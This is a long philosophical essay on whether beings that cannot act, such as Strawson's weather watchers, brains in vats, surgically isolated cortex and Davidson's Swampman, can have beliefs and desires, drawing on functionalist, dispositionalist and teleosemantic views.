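Putnam compared pain to polio. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, but the word refers to the disease that normally causes them, so a person can have polio without the symptoms. Pain, too, can occur without the behaviour it usually causes.

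A behaviourist may reply that a super-super-spartan *would* scream if he did not want to hide his pain. But this reply relies on a desire, so it runs into the familiar circularity. Putnam's argument therefore works against any attempt to define mental states one at a time without using mental words. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that any well-known philosopher held such a strict view, and Owens (2014) argues that Gilbert Ryle, the usual example, was not a behaviourist.

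In 2017 Schwitzgebel replied to Putnam on behalf of less strict dispositionalists, who allow that a disposition shows itself only when nothing interferes. He imagined a planet whose inhabitants keep their one pool of water pure with membranes that instantly enclose anything that falls in. Sugar never dissolves there, but it is still soluble. The super-super-spartans' determination to hide their pain interferes with screaming in much the same way. Schwitzgebel added that they also keep their inner dispositions, since they still complain silently to themselves and draw conclusions from what they feel. His own dispositional theory covers belief and other attitudes, not pain.

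Super-spartans are less useful as an argument about belief, because they can act, and keeping a straight face is itself an action. It is also hard to hide a belief completely without acting on it. A woman who wanted to hide her belief that it was raining might leave her umbrella at home and stroll through the puddles, but she would do so *because* she believed it was raining. A thinker whose beliefs have no effect on what she does would have to be unable to do anything.

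### Rooted to the ground

Strawson's weather watchers are sentient, intelligent beings who live scattered over the surface of a planet, rooted like trees, and take a deep interest in the local weather. Overgaard (2012), in *Visual perception and self-movement*, quotes Strawson's description of one of them. It looks at the sky and hopes that the clouds will bring rain. It sees a seed lodge between two rocks by the river, comes to believe that a tree may grow there, and hopes that one will. In a passage reproduced in a blog post, *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), Strawson writes that weather watchers are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior". They lack the necessary physiology, and he adds that they are "not even disposed to behave in any way".

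Strawson uses "behaviour" to mean what others could observe. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, contrasts this with the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. A weather watcher may therefore be able to count the clouds, try to remember last spring, or deliberately turn its attention from the river to the sky.

One can set out Strawson's argument in four steps:

1. There could be weather watchers, which have beliefs and desires but cannot behave in any way.
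2. They are not disposed to behave in any way either.
3. If having a belief or a desire consisted even partly in being disposed to behave, then a creature with no such dispositions would have no beliefs or desires.
4. So having a belief or a desire does not consist, even partly, in being disposed to behave.

A dispositionalist cannot treat weather watchers as she treated the paralysed volunteers. The drug masked the volunteers' readiness to act, and they moved again once it wore off. A weather watcher could move only if it were given muscles, nerves and some way of controlling them, so nothing is holding back a movement its body would otherwise make. Similarly, a lead ball does not have a masked disposition to shatter just because it would shatter if someone turned it into glass.

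She also cannot easily excuse weather watchers by saying that they would act if all else were equal. Total paralysis is a good excuse for a human being not to take an umbrella because it is abnormal for humans, but weather watchers are always in that condition.

### Giving a weather watcher legs

One might object that weather watchers do have dispositions to act, since one that hated getting wet would walk to shelter when it rained if it had legs. Milligan sets out and accepts Strawson's reply that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Without some such limit, almost everything would have almost every disposition. Milligan supposes, for example, that he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals as his body has no such disposition, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it into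 a copy of him.

This limit is plainly right about the chemicals but less clearly right about weather watchers. To make the chemicals applaud Wagner, one would have to give them an opinion of him as well as hands. The weather watcher already believes that it is raining and dislikes getting wet. If it can deliberately do sums, it is also an agent of a sort.

However, somebody would have to connect the legs to its brain, and there are many ways to do that. In another chapter, *‘Mental’*, Strawson imagines removing a dreamlessly sleeping man's brain and plugging it into a machine that turns its activity into a light show. The pattern of lights would depend on the machine as well as on the brain. Similarly, an engineer could wire up a weather watcher so that its belief in rain made it walk to shelter, or made it hop on the spot instead. The first wiring seems correct only because we already take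 the state to be a belief in rain. A dispositionalist therefore cannot explain what makes it that belief by appealing to what the creature would do under the correct wiring.

She could instead suppose that the engineer connects the legs at random and the weather watcher learns to use them by trial and error, much as the man with the brain implant learned to control a tone. Once it could walk, it would head for shelter without any more information about the weather. That is a better reply, but the creature would first have to learn which efforts moved which leg, and what walking achieved.

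Milligan proposes a further limit that would exclude this kind of learning. He holds that a disposition's triggering conditions cannot include a change in someone's beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would bring it about. Otherwise, he says, one could credit Gandhi with a disposition to mass murder, because he would have killed people if he had come to think it desirable and the conditions had been right. By this standard, a weather watcher that could learn to walk to shelter has only a disposition to *acquire* a disposition. Milligan cites Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, for the view that the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one is a quibble in this case.

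This seems to matter, because most adults could learn Finnish but do not already speak it. The comparison is imperfect, though, since lessons would give them the language, whereas learning to walk would not give the weather watcher its belief about the rain. The creature already had that belief and could act on it as soon as it could walk.

A defender of the link between belief and action might therefore say that a belief is a state *suited* to guiding action in any creature that can act. A weather watcher's belief could meet that requirement. But a defender who weakens the link this much concedes Strawson's main point, because a creature could then believe something without being disposed to do anything.

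### Do they really want rain?

Other philosophers agree that weather watchers have no dispositions to act and conclude that they have no desires. According to *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker take this view in *Desires Without Guises* (2017). They hold that a desire is a disposition to act, and that a person cannot desire something if she regards every kind of act as useless for bringing it about.

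Read literally, the added condition does not exclude weather watchers. A weather watcher that had never thought about whether prayer works would not regard prayer as useless, and could pray silently for rain. The claim that desire is a disposition to act does exclude them, but Strawson's example calls that claim into question.

The blog's author thinks that weather watchers could have desires but that nobody would have a reason to ascribe any to them, since we ascribe desires to explain what creatures do. Lacking evidence of desires doesn't mean there are none, just as a magnetic field doesn't vanish when someone breaks the compass that was detecting it, an example the post uses in a different context.

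If weather watchers have no desires, they may not have beliefs either. Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of the believer's desires, so on his account a creature without desires cannot have beliefs.

People want things they can do nothing about, such as fine weather or a victory for their team. Yet someone who wants rain would probably press a button if she thought it would make rain. Milligan looks for a want that involves not even this readiness to act. He imagines a man whose best friend theorizes that torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The man has no interest in torter, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants torter to be H2O. He knows of nothing he could do to make it so. Because he cares about it only for his friend's sake, he has no reason to gaze wistfully at the stars or to act out of frustration.

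Milligan's example is persuasive, but the man acts on most of his other desires. A functionalist could say that his wish about torter counts as a desire because it is the same sort of state as the ones that lead him to act. None of a weather watcher's states ever leads it to act, so the example does not show that *all* of a creature's desires could be like the man's wish about torter.

Strawson suggests that the weather watcher's hope for rain is a desire because of its connection with pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that wanting is not a disposition to act, but argues that Strawson repeats his opponents' mistake. Action and pleasure both typically accompany wanting in human beings, and Roughley sees no reason to treat only one of them as essential. A man may want a cold shower because he thinks it is good for his health, for example, without expecting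 to enjoy it.

Roughley then imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", which feel neither pleasure nor displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. He thinks this is enough for wanting, because to want something, such as rain, is to have an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that it rains".

But very little now distinguishes a want from a forecast. A disaffected weather watcher notices that the rain meets its standard, much as a forecaster notices that the rain fits her prediction. Roughley lists other typical effects of wanting something, such as daydreaming about it and quickly noticing signs of it, but he thinks one could imagine a weather watcher without these too.

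Strawson's original weather watchers do not have this problem. Sunshine surprises a weather watcher that expects rain and disappoints one that wants rain. A weather watcher can have either reaction without the other, so it has one state that works like a belief and another that works like a desire. These inner reactions help distinguish the two states, as behaviour does in Stalnaker's definitions.

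Roughley also holds that a creature must be able to believe things to want anything, but that it could arguably believe things without being able to want anything. If he is right, someone could deny that weather watchers have desires and still accept that they have beliefs.

### Seeing a rock from one side

Strawson assumes that weather watchers can see the rocks and the river. In *What do Weather Watchers See?* (2007), Thor Grünbaum and Søren Overgaard dispute this, arguing that a creature must experience its own voluntary movements to perceive objects in space.

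By 2012 Overgaard had dropped the requirement that the movements be voluntary. His argument starts from the fact that a person sees only the side of a coffee cup that faces her, yet the cup looks like a solid thing with a back. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and Alva Noë both explained this by saying that she implicitly understands how her view would change if she moved. Overgaard thinks a creature would lack this understanding if it had no idea of itself as moving or as something that others could move.

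Suppose the rim of the cup looks circular and then gradually comes to look elliptical. The cup may be changing shape or tilting, or the viewer may be moving. A person can tell a tilt from a change of shape by moving to a place from which the rim would look circular again if the cup had only tilted. Overgaard thinks this distinction would hardly make sense to a creature that could not conceive of moving, or being moved, in this way. It would therefore not see the cup as an object separate from its own experience. Schellenberg (2007), in *Action and Self-Location in Perception*, makes the related claim that perceiving an object's intrinsic spatial properties requires perceiving it as something perceivable from other places.

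A weather watcher might think of the far side of the rock as the side its neighbour across the river can see. Overgaard considers a similar suggestion and objects that the creature would first have to perceive the neighbour as something out there in space.

Overgaard's main target is the philosopher Peter Poellner, not Strawson. Poellner suggested that subjects paralysed from birth might perceive ordinary objects even if they could not think of themselves as actively moving through space. Overgaard accepts that paralysed people can see such objects. He also points out that weather watchers may be able to think of themselves as moving, because in Strawson's "rooting story" they are active and mobile when young and become immobile later.

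A weather watcher that had not been mobile in its youth could still get some idea of movement from being moved. A passenger on a moving train sees the whole landscape stream past, which does not happen when a single object moves. A weather watcher that swayed in the wind would have a little of this experience, though Overgaard suspects that a creature would need a fairly wide variety of movements, including movement around objects.

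Overgaard's conclusion is also weaker than it first appears. He asks whether we can make a completely motionless creature's experience fully intelligible to us, and he grants that we may find no contradiction in the idea that it has experiences like ours. He also allows that an understanding of three-dimensional objects might be innate, though he thinks this leaves the experience unexplained. Strawson needs only the possibility that such a creature has these experiences. And if Overgaard is right, weather watchers might lose their beliefs about seeds and rocks but keep simpler ones, such as that it is colder than it was a moment ago.

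### Does the story assume its conclusion?

Strawson stipulates that weather watchers have beliefs and desires. According to Overgaard, he thinks the example disproves any necessary link between moving and seeing unless somebody can show that the example is incoherent. But a story can sound coherent even if what it describes is impossible. For centuries, for example, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only an unmarked ruler and compasses, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method works for every angle.

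The story can be retold without the disputed words. Drops fall on a weather watcher, and it feels cold. It silently says "rain again" to itself, concludes that the river will rise, pictures the water carrying off the seed, and feels uneasy. When it notices that the drops are only spray from a waterfall, it is surprised and relieved. Anyone who denies that it believed it was raining has to say what was missing, other than the ability to act. One possible answer is that its silent words mean nothing, because weather watchers cannot talk to one another and so could not have learned the word "rain" from a neighbour. But a creature might have inborn concepts, or think in images.

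The retelling relies heavily on experience, which Strawson would welcome. In *'Mental'* he makes experience the mark of the mind and argues that only a being capable of experience can have any mental properties. He considers Louis, who is in a dreamless sleep but still believes that water is wet. Strawson compares Louis's brain to a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet. A disc on a shelf contains no music, but it is a recording of that quartet because of what one hears when it plays. Likewise, Louis has the belief partly because of the conscious thoughts his brain would produce in the right circumstances, and partly because of his past acquaintance with water. This makes Strawson something of a dispositionalist, though about experience rather than behaviour, and brings him closer to Schwitzgebel than one might expect.

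It is also hard to explain how weather watchers could have come to exist, because natural selection can hardly favour intelligence that never affects what a creature does. The rooting story solves this problem, since a clever young weather watcher could choose a better place to settle, but it also gives every weather watcher a history of acting. Testing whether belief depends on such a history requires a version with no mobile youth and no mobile ancestors, and it is then a mystery why the creatures have minds at all. That does not rule them out, but it makes them less like any creature whose beliefs we know how to recognise.

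Some functionalists could accept that weather watchers are imaginable and still keep their view. Roughley describes Strawson's target as conceptual functionalism, which builds the link with action into the *concept* of wanting. Crane (1992) sets out a different version in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, published two years before Strawson's book. Crane treats Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire as one fragment of a much longer functionalist account. The full account would define these states, but people might learn parts of it from scientific investigation and not just by reflecting on what the words mean.

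This matters because imagination is a poor guide to what a thing is. Someone ignorant of chemistry can imagine water that contains no hydrogen, but there is no such water. If the link between belief and action were a similar scientific discovery, imagining weather watchers would show only that the ordinary concept of belief does not require action. Crane does not say that the link is such a discovery, and a functionalist who did would need more evidence than observations of creatures that move.

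Weather watchers are compatible with what Crane considers essential to functionalism, because their beliefs have causes and effects. The belief in rain, for example, makes the creature uneasy about the seed. But weather watchers are a problem for accounts such as Stalnaker's that define belief by what it disposes the believer to *do*.

### Counting by population

A functionalist can also challenge the step in Strawson's argument which says that a creature with no dispositions to behave has no beliefs. Perhaps a belief is a state that *typically* leads to action, so an atypical creature could have beliefs that never do. David Lewis gave a reply of this kind for pain in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980).

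Lewis imagined a madman whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to get rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to pain just as we do but whose body works by hydraulics. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain. He proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that injuries typically cause in human beings and that typically makes them groan and seek relief. The Martian is in the state that plays this role in Martians. To decide which population is appropriate, Lewis suggested four considerations, which can conflict:

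- The population should perhaps be us, since the concept of pain is ours.
- The creature itself should belong to the population.
- The creature should preferably not be exceptional in the population.
- The population should be a natural kind, such as a species.

The same proposal works for belief. Suppose that rain typically causes a certain brain state in human beings, and that this state typically makes people who want to stay dry take their umbrellas. A completely paralysed woman in that state believes that it is raining because the state plays that role in other people, whether paralysis has masked her readiness to act or destroyed it. Lewis's proposal can therefore handle every real case of paralysis, and even a person who had never controlled a muscle, provided that her brain had developed normally enough to be in the same state.

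It does not work for a whole species of weather watchers. None of them ever acts, so no state typically leads to action in their population. A functionalist could compare them with us instead, but they belong to a different species and, as rooted creatures on another planet, need not have brain states like ours.

The rooting story helps the functionalist only a little. Suppose weather watchers can move for two years and are then rooted for ninety-eight. If the population is stable and all of them live to a hundred, only about two percent can move at any one time, so the typical weather watcher would still do nothing. A functionalist could count only the young in deciding what a belief typically does, but she would need a reason for ignoring the other 98 percent.

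Lewis considered a harder case, a creature whose supposed pain plays the wrong role, whose body is unlike ours, and which has no fellows in whom the state plays the right role. He denied that such a creature could be in pain. Weather watchers have many fellows, but none that act, so he could also deny that they have beliefs.

Lewis's proposal has an odd consequence for two weather watchers that are exactly alike inside, both watching the rain and worrying about a seed. One belongs to Strawson's species. The other belongs to a species whose members walk about, but an inherited defect has kept it rooted all its life. On Lewis's proposal, the second can believe that it is raining and the first cannot, although neither would notice any difference if they changed places. Some philosophers think that what a state represents can depend on the thinker's surroundings or ancestry, so they may accept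 this, but it is harder to accept that whether a creature has any beliefs at all depends on whether its relatives can walk.

Another of Lewis's ideas suits weather watchers better. In his 1972 account of defining mental states together, a state can count as a belief if it fits *most* of what people commonly say about beliefs. Much of what they say concerns what causes beliefs and how beliefs lead to other beliefs, hopes and surprise. A weather watcher could have a state that fits enough of this to count as a belief that it is raining, even if no member of its species ever took shelter.

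## Brains in vats and Swampman

Unlike weather watchers, whose bodies do nothing, a brain in a vat seems to have no body at all. In the usual story, a tank keeps the brain alive while a supercomputer sends its nerves the signals that eyes, ears and skin would have sent. Philosophers mostly use the story to ask how anybody can know that the world around them is real. Whether the brain can act depends on what the computer does with the signals the brain sends out. Even though it has no hand to pick up an umbrella, it may therefore not be an ideal example of an inert thinker.

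### Four brains

Imagine that surgeons remove the brain of the woman with the umbrella. Philosophers often run together four different cases:

- The *recently removed brain* left her body yesterday. The computer gives it a simulated body in a simulated street, and she has not noticed any change.
- The *lifelong vat brain* has the same kind of connections but has never had a body.
- The *receiving brain* gets signals from the computer, but the computer ignores everything it sends out.
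- The *sealed brain* gets no signals, and nothing it sends out reaches anything.

To give the recently removed brain a life that seems ordinary, the computer has to respond to it. When the woman decides to look left, her brain sends a command along the stumps of the nerves to her eye muscles. The computer detects the command and shifts the scene to the right. When she decides to take her umbrella, she sees a hand close round the handle and feels the umbrella's weight. A lifelong vat brain can do all this too, and it could have learned to use its simulated hands by trial and error, as babies learn to use real ones.

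Neither brain has muscles, so strictly speaking neither has any motor output, but the woman can move a simulated body. She acts on her beliefs and finds out whether she has succeeded, so she is not inert in any sense that matters to an argument about belief and action. A dispositionalist can say that she believes it is raining because she is ready to take the simulated umbrella. The receiving brain is more like a paralysed volunteer, who sees the rain and can do nothing about it.

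The recently removed brain also has forty years of experience with real umbrellas. The natural view that its beliefs survive the operation is supported by a principle that Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, calls mental inertia. According to this principle, changes outside a person's head do not significantly alter the course of her thoughts until they change something inside it. If the surgeons worked fast enough, a woman who was wondering whether to wait for the rain to stop would go on wondering. The principle applies equally if the surgeons connect her brain to nothing, so a newly sealed brain would keep its beliefs, at least at first.

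### What a lifelong vat brain can think about

The lifelong vat brain raises a different problem, because it has never encountered rain. Hilary Putnam made this kind of brain famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes his version as a world that contains only brains, a vat and a laboratory of supercomputers, all of which came about at random. The random origin matters because it rules out a programmer who had seen real trees and used that knowledge in the simulation.

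Putnam compared the brain's words to a line that an ant leaves in the sand. The line may happen to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant has never seen Churchill, and the line is not a picture of him. Looking right is not enough for one thing to represent another. His argument about the brain runs roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to trees only if the people who use it have some suitable causal connection with trees, such as having seen them or having learned the word from somebody who had.
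2. The lifelong vat brain has no such connection with trees. Nor does it have one with vats. It does depend on a vat to stay alive, but it depends on the vat equally for every word it uses, so this cannot be what makes the word "vat" refer to vats.
3. So when the brain thinks "there is a tree" or "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking about trees or vats.

Putnam wanted to use this conclusion against scepticism. He argued that anyone who can wonder whether she has always been a brain in a vat can think about vats, and therefore has not always been one. His argument does not apply to a woman whose brain was removed and put in a vat yesterday. Her word "tree" still refers to trees, so she is wrong when she thinks there is one in front of her.

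Putnam's argument changes what the vat brain believes but still leaves it believing something, so it is less of a threat than it seems to the idea that inert thinkers can have beliefs. Putnam suggested that the brain's word "tree" might refer to trees in the simulation, or to whatever in the computer produces the experience of a tree. If so, the brain has beliefs, and many of them are true. When it thinks "it's raining", it is right if the program is running simulated rain.

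Putnam's argument becomes more threatening to the idea that a brain in a vat has beliefs as the brain's connections disappear. A brain that has received signals from a computer all its life can still have thoughts about that computer. A brain that has been sealed all its life has had no contact with anything outside itself, so someone who accepts Putnam's first step has to ask whether its states are about anything in particular. A state that was about nothing, not even something imaginary, would hardly be a belief.

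### Content from experience alone

Some philosophers think Putnam's first step leaves out the most basic way a thought can be about something. Horgan and Tienson (2002), who later developed the view with George Graham, argue that conscious experience alone determines much of what people think. Thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, although the same animals would make both thoughts true. On their view, a thinker who has the first experience thereby has the first thought.

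They ask the reader to imagine a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like the reader's own. It might be a brain in a vat. Both seem to see a picture hanging crooked. The experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the one who has it and that picture is crooked. Both could go on to test it, or seem to, by holding up a level, and both could seem to discover that the picture was a hologram. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the two experiences have the same content, whatever the surroundings are really like. They then argue:

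1. Much of what people think and perceive depends, for its content, on experience alone.
2. Experience depends on nothing outside the brain, except as a cause.
3. So much of what people think and perceive depends, for its content, on nothing outside the brain.

Horgan and Tienson accept part of Putnam's view, but they distinguish wide from narrow truth conditions. A vat brain may have a thought that it would express as "Bill Clinton was president", but the thought is not about Clinton if the brain has never had any connection with him. Its wide truth conditions therefore differ from those of an ordinary person's thought. The narrow truth conditions match, because each thought presupposes that there is a man of a certain description and is true only if such a man was president. Brian Loar draws a similar distinction in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*. His isolated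 twin's thoughts share the "apparent directedness" of his own, even if they do not refer to the same things.

If this is right, an inert thinker can believe that it is raining without muscles or a past, as long as she has the right experience within a rich enough mental life. But Horgan and Tienson's main reason for counting the vat brain's states as beliefs is that the brain experiences them as playing the usual role of beliefs, which includes leading it to act, or apparently act, appropriately. A lifelong receiving brain never even seems to itself to act. Horgan and Tienson would probably still say that it has beliefs, because they hold that any creature with the experience of believing something thereby believes it, even if the rest of its experience is very different. But this argument relies less on the comparison with an ordinary believer.

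Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that experience could fix content only if the two varied together in a certain way, and that nobody has shown they do. They find too little reason to accept that experience fixes content even for beliefs that come directly from perception, and they find reason to doubt it for other thoughts.

The view also has trouble with a sleeper's beliefs, since there is nothing it is like for her to hold them. Schiller describes three responses in *Phenomenal Dispositions*. One can deny that such dormant states have any content, claim that they involve experience after all, or treat them as dispositions to have the relevant conscious thought. Most defenders choose the last, which is close to how Strawson treated the sleeping Louis.

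Schiller argues against it with the example of Tom, who leaves his office keys in the cupholder of an exercise bike and sets off for his office. Schiller thinks Tom believes the keys are in his pocket, because he is on his way to unlock a door. Yet if Tom stopped to think about it, he would judge that they were not there. If Schiller is right, a belief can guide what a person does even when he is not ready to think the corresponding thought. One could reply that Tom is walking out of habit and has no belief about his keys at all. In any case, only action would reveal a belief like Tom's, so in a thinker who never acts it would be undetectable, and perhaps impossible.

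### What a working vat would need

Horgan and Tienson assume that a brain in a vat could have normal experiences. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) consider what engineers would have to build to make this possible.

The vat's builders would first have to keep the brain alive. It needs a fluid to float in and a supply of something like blood, with pumps and filters to deliver oxygen and glucose and remove waste. When a group of neurons becomes more active, blood flow to that area has to change to match. Much of this activity starts within the brain rather than in response to input, so nobody could program the supply in advance. The vat would have to adjust to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain would have to help regulate the vat, as it helps regulate a heart and lungs.

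The engineers would then have to imitate the senses. For sight, they would need to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in a pattern that changed correctly with each command to move the eyes. They could not store a picture for every possible sequence of movements, because there are far too many, and even the fastest machine could not compute them all in time. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real artificial sense organs and limbs and let it control them. By this point the engineers have replaced the woman's body, because they have built a system that sustains itself and controls its own dealings with the world.

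The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had reached a similar conclusion, but he suspected that a brain given imitation bodily signals would not have an entirely normal mind. Lawrence Shapiro objected that if the signals were exactly right, nothing could make the mind abnormal. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by arguing that identical signals do not guarantee identical brain states. The brain is so sensitive to small differences in its own activity that two copies would soon diverge. Since most of a brain's inputs result from what it has just done, the right inputs for each copy would diverge too.

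Thompson and Cosmelli use all this to defend a version of the enactive approach, which Noë also defends, against Ned Block. Block holds that a brain in the right state would have the corresponding experience even if it had formed by chance in empty space, although its states would not represent the same things. Thompson and Cosmelli see no reason to believe this. They write that a stomach making its usual motions outside a body is not digesting anything, and a bodiless brain is not experiencing anything. One might reply that we can at least imagine a bodiless brain with experiences, but they answer that nobody knows what to imagine. It might be neurons alone, or neurons together with the glial and immune cells that affect memory and mood.

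They make a good case that a brain needs something to keep it alive and respond to its needs, but a weaker case that it needs limbs. Artificial limbs would be necessary to reproduce the experience of walking down a street, but a person can be conscious without that experience. The paralysed volunteers could not move their limbs or eyes, but they were fully awake. Engineers building a receiving brain would therefore need a life-support system much like a body, but could leave out the arms and legs. The result would arguably be embodied but still inert.

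### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons have created something close to a sealed brain. When drugs do not control a child's severe epilepsy, surgeons may perform a hemispherotomy, which disconnects a large part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere. They cut its links with the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the thalamus, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected cortex can no longer affect any muscle, and it receives no sensory input, except possibly smell in some patients. The child wakes up and relies on the other hemisphere to talk and go to school.

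In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) examined recordings of the brain's electrical activity in ten such children, taken before the operation and between about seven months and three years afterwards. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the back part of one in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings, but after surgery the isolated cortex produced large waves with fewer than two cycles a second, which are typical of deep sleep.

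The researchers also measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls from slow frequencies to fast ones, because a steeper fall usually goes with a lower level of consciousness. They compared the results with recordings of 44 healthy children awake and asleep. The slope in the connected hemisphere matched that of the awake children. The slope in the isolated cortex was between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, and in nine of the ten patients it was outside the range for awake children.

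Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They are cautious because slow waves do not always mean unconsciousness. People woken from non-REM sleep report dreams in a sizeable minority of cases, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small patch of tissue with wake-like activity.

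A later study left open the possibility of awareness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, searched brain scans of eight isolated hemispheres for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people remember or daydream. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together, much as it does in healthy people. But the usual opposition between this network and other areas was weaker, which Bauer and colleagues take to suggest that consciousness is reduced, if present at all. They regard the network's activity as necessary for consciousness but not as proof of it. The network can also survive in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma, so their result is compatible with the electrical recordings, which seem to be the better evidence.

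The operation that stops the cortex from acting also cuts it off from the structures below it that keep a person awake, and Colombo and colleagues think this is the main reason it falls asleep. The connected hemisphere also lost its links with the opposite cortex, but it kept its inputs from below and showed no significant slowing. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who lose the pathways to the muscles instead, stay awake, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the cortex falls asleep because it can no longer act. A whole brain in a vat would keep its brainstem and thalamus, so we can infer little about its behaviour from an isolated hemisphere.

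Even if the isolated cortex is in something like permanent sleep, it could still hold beliefs, because sleepers hold many. It was part of the child's brain while she was learning about her family and her house, and it may still contain traces of what she learned. But sleepers can wake up and use what they know, while the isolated cortex could do so only if someone reconnected it, which no surgeon can do. The traces no longer do anything that beliefs do, so anyone who calls them beliefs will have to appeal to how they got there.

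### Swampman

Donald Davidson invented a thinker with the opposite problem, who can do everything a believer does but has no past. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to go on writing philosophy, and nobody can tell him from the original.

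Swampman can act, for example by taking an umbrella when it rains, but he has no history of acting, not even through ancestors. His case therefore helps distinguish theories that tie belief to a present readiness to act from theories that tie it to the past. According to simple versions of dispositionalism and functionalism, he believes that it is raining as soon as he feels the drops.

Davidson disagreed. He argued that Swampman cannot *recognise* a friend, because he has never met one, and cannot mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the word. He also denied that Swampman has any thoughts. This is surprising in a leading interpretationist, since Swampman's behaviour is as easy to interpret as Davidson's own. Davidson evidently thought that good interpretation also depends on how a speaker's words came to be connected with things.

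Teleosemantics leads to the same verdict for a different reason. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) starts from the fact that true beliefs help people get what they want. On his account, a belief is true under the conditions in which the actions it prompts will satisfy the person's desires. A desire is satisfied by the effect for which selection favoured it, either in the evolution of the species or in the person's own learning. His example is a woman who keeps wanting to visit a spot in a park and cannot say whether she goes for the flowers or the quiet. He thinks there is a right answer, which depends on which past effect has kept the desire going.

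Swampman's desires are a few minutes old, so nothing has kept them going. Rain puts his brain into a state that makes him reach for an umbrella, but no process ever favoured that state for having that effect. The state therefore has no purpose, and without a purpose it cannot be true or false. Fred Dretske, another defender of this approach, argued similarly that if lightning in a junkyard produced a copy of his car with a stuck needle where the fuel gauge should be, the needle would not be broken, because it was never supposed to indicate anything.

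Most philosophers find this verdict on Swampman absurd, and Papineau accepts that it counts against his theory. He considers several replies:

- *Other beliefs depend on history too.* Someone on a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid from H2O would not have beliefs about water, even if her brain were just like ours. Papineau thinks this helps only a little. People readily accept the example about water without any theory, but they do not readily accept that a perfect copy of a person has no beliefs.
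- *People may not really be imagining an accident.* They may be picturing a being that some power designed, such as a philosopher who needs an example. A designed being would have states with purposes, and so with content.
- *The theory does not try to capture what people mean by "belief".* It is a proposal about what beliefs turn out to be, as chemists proposed that water is H2O. Such discoveries sometimes overturn ordinary judgements about unusual cases.

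Papineau relies mainly on the last reply, but it works only if there is independent evidence for the theory. He argues that people's brains differ in their physical details, but people follow the same psychological patterns, such as doing what they think will get them what they want. He says it would be incredible for so many different arrangements to produce the same pattern unless some process had selected them for it.

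This is a good reason to think that selection explains why human beings have beliefs, but a weaker reason to think that having beliefs *consists* in having been through selection. The same distinction between what causes thinking and what thinking is was a problem for the claim about extinction of thought in paralysed patients. Swampman is by definition an incredible coincidence. If the pattern can exist even once without selection, Papineau needs a further reason to deny that it amounts to belief.

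Fisher imagines a planet that receives a pulse of radiation from its star a hundred times a second. Its inhabitants have evolved brains that work properly only with the pulses. One of them, Paula, is driving on a motorway and has just seen the sign for her exit. On Earth, Edna is nervously playing the saxophone. For an instant between two pulses, their brains happen to be exactly alike. Fisher thinks it is obvious that Paula believes she is near her exit and Edna does not. He concludes that the present state of a brain does not determine what its owner believes. If he is right, Horgan and Tienson are wrong to say that experience depends only on the brain.

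Fisher moves both brains into identical vats before the next pulse reaches Paula, so that future pulses can't explain the difference. The principle of mental inertia implies that each brain continues its own train of thought, even though the brains and their surroundings now match completely and only their histories differ.

The interval between pulses in the example is a hundredth of a second, which is probably too short for a brain to have a distinct thought. A believer may need to go through a pattern of changes that takes longer. That would make recent history relevant, but not evolution, and Fisher leaves open which parts of a thinker's history matter. If one second of history is enough, Swampman meets the requirement one second after he comes into existence.

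### A heart that cannot pump

Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about whose past counts, and this matters more for inert thinkers than the verdict on Swampman does.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a brain state becomes a belief through the individual's own learning. Suppose that rain regularly produces a certain state in a child's brain. The child happens to run indoors while in that state and stays dry. When she does it again, learning strengthens the link between the state and running indoors. The state now makes her run *because* it indicates rain. On his view, this gives the state the function of indicating rain and makes it a belief. He did not think that inborn reflexes involve such beliefs. Evolution may explain why there are moths that dive when they hear a bat, but no individual moth has learned to dive because of what the sound indicates.

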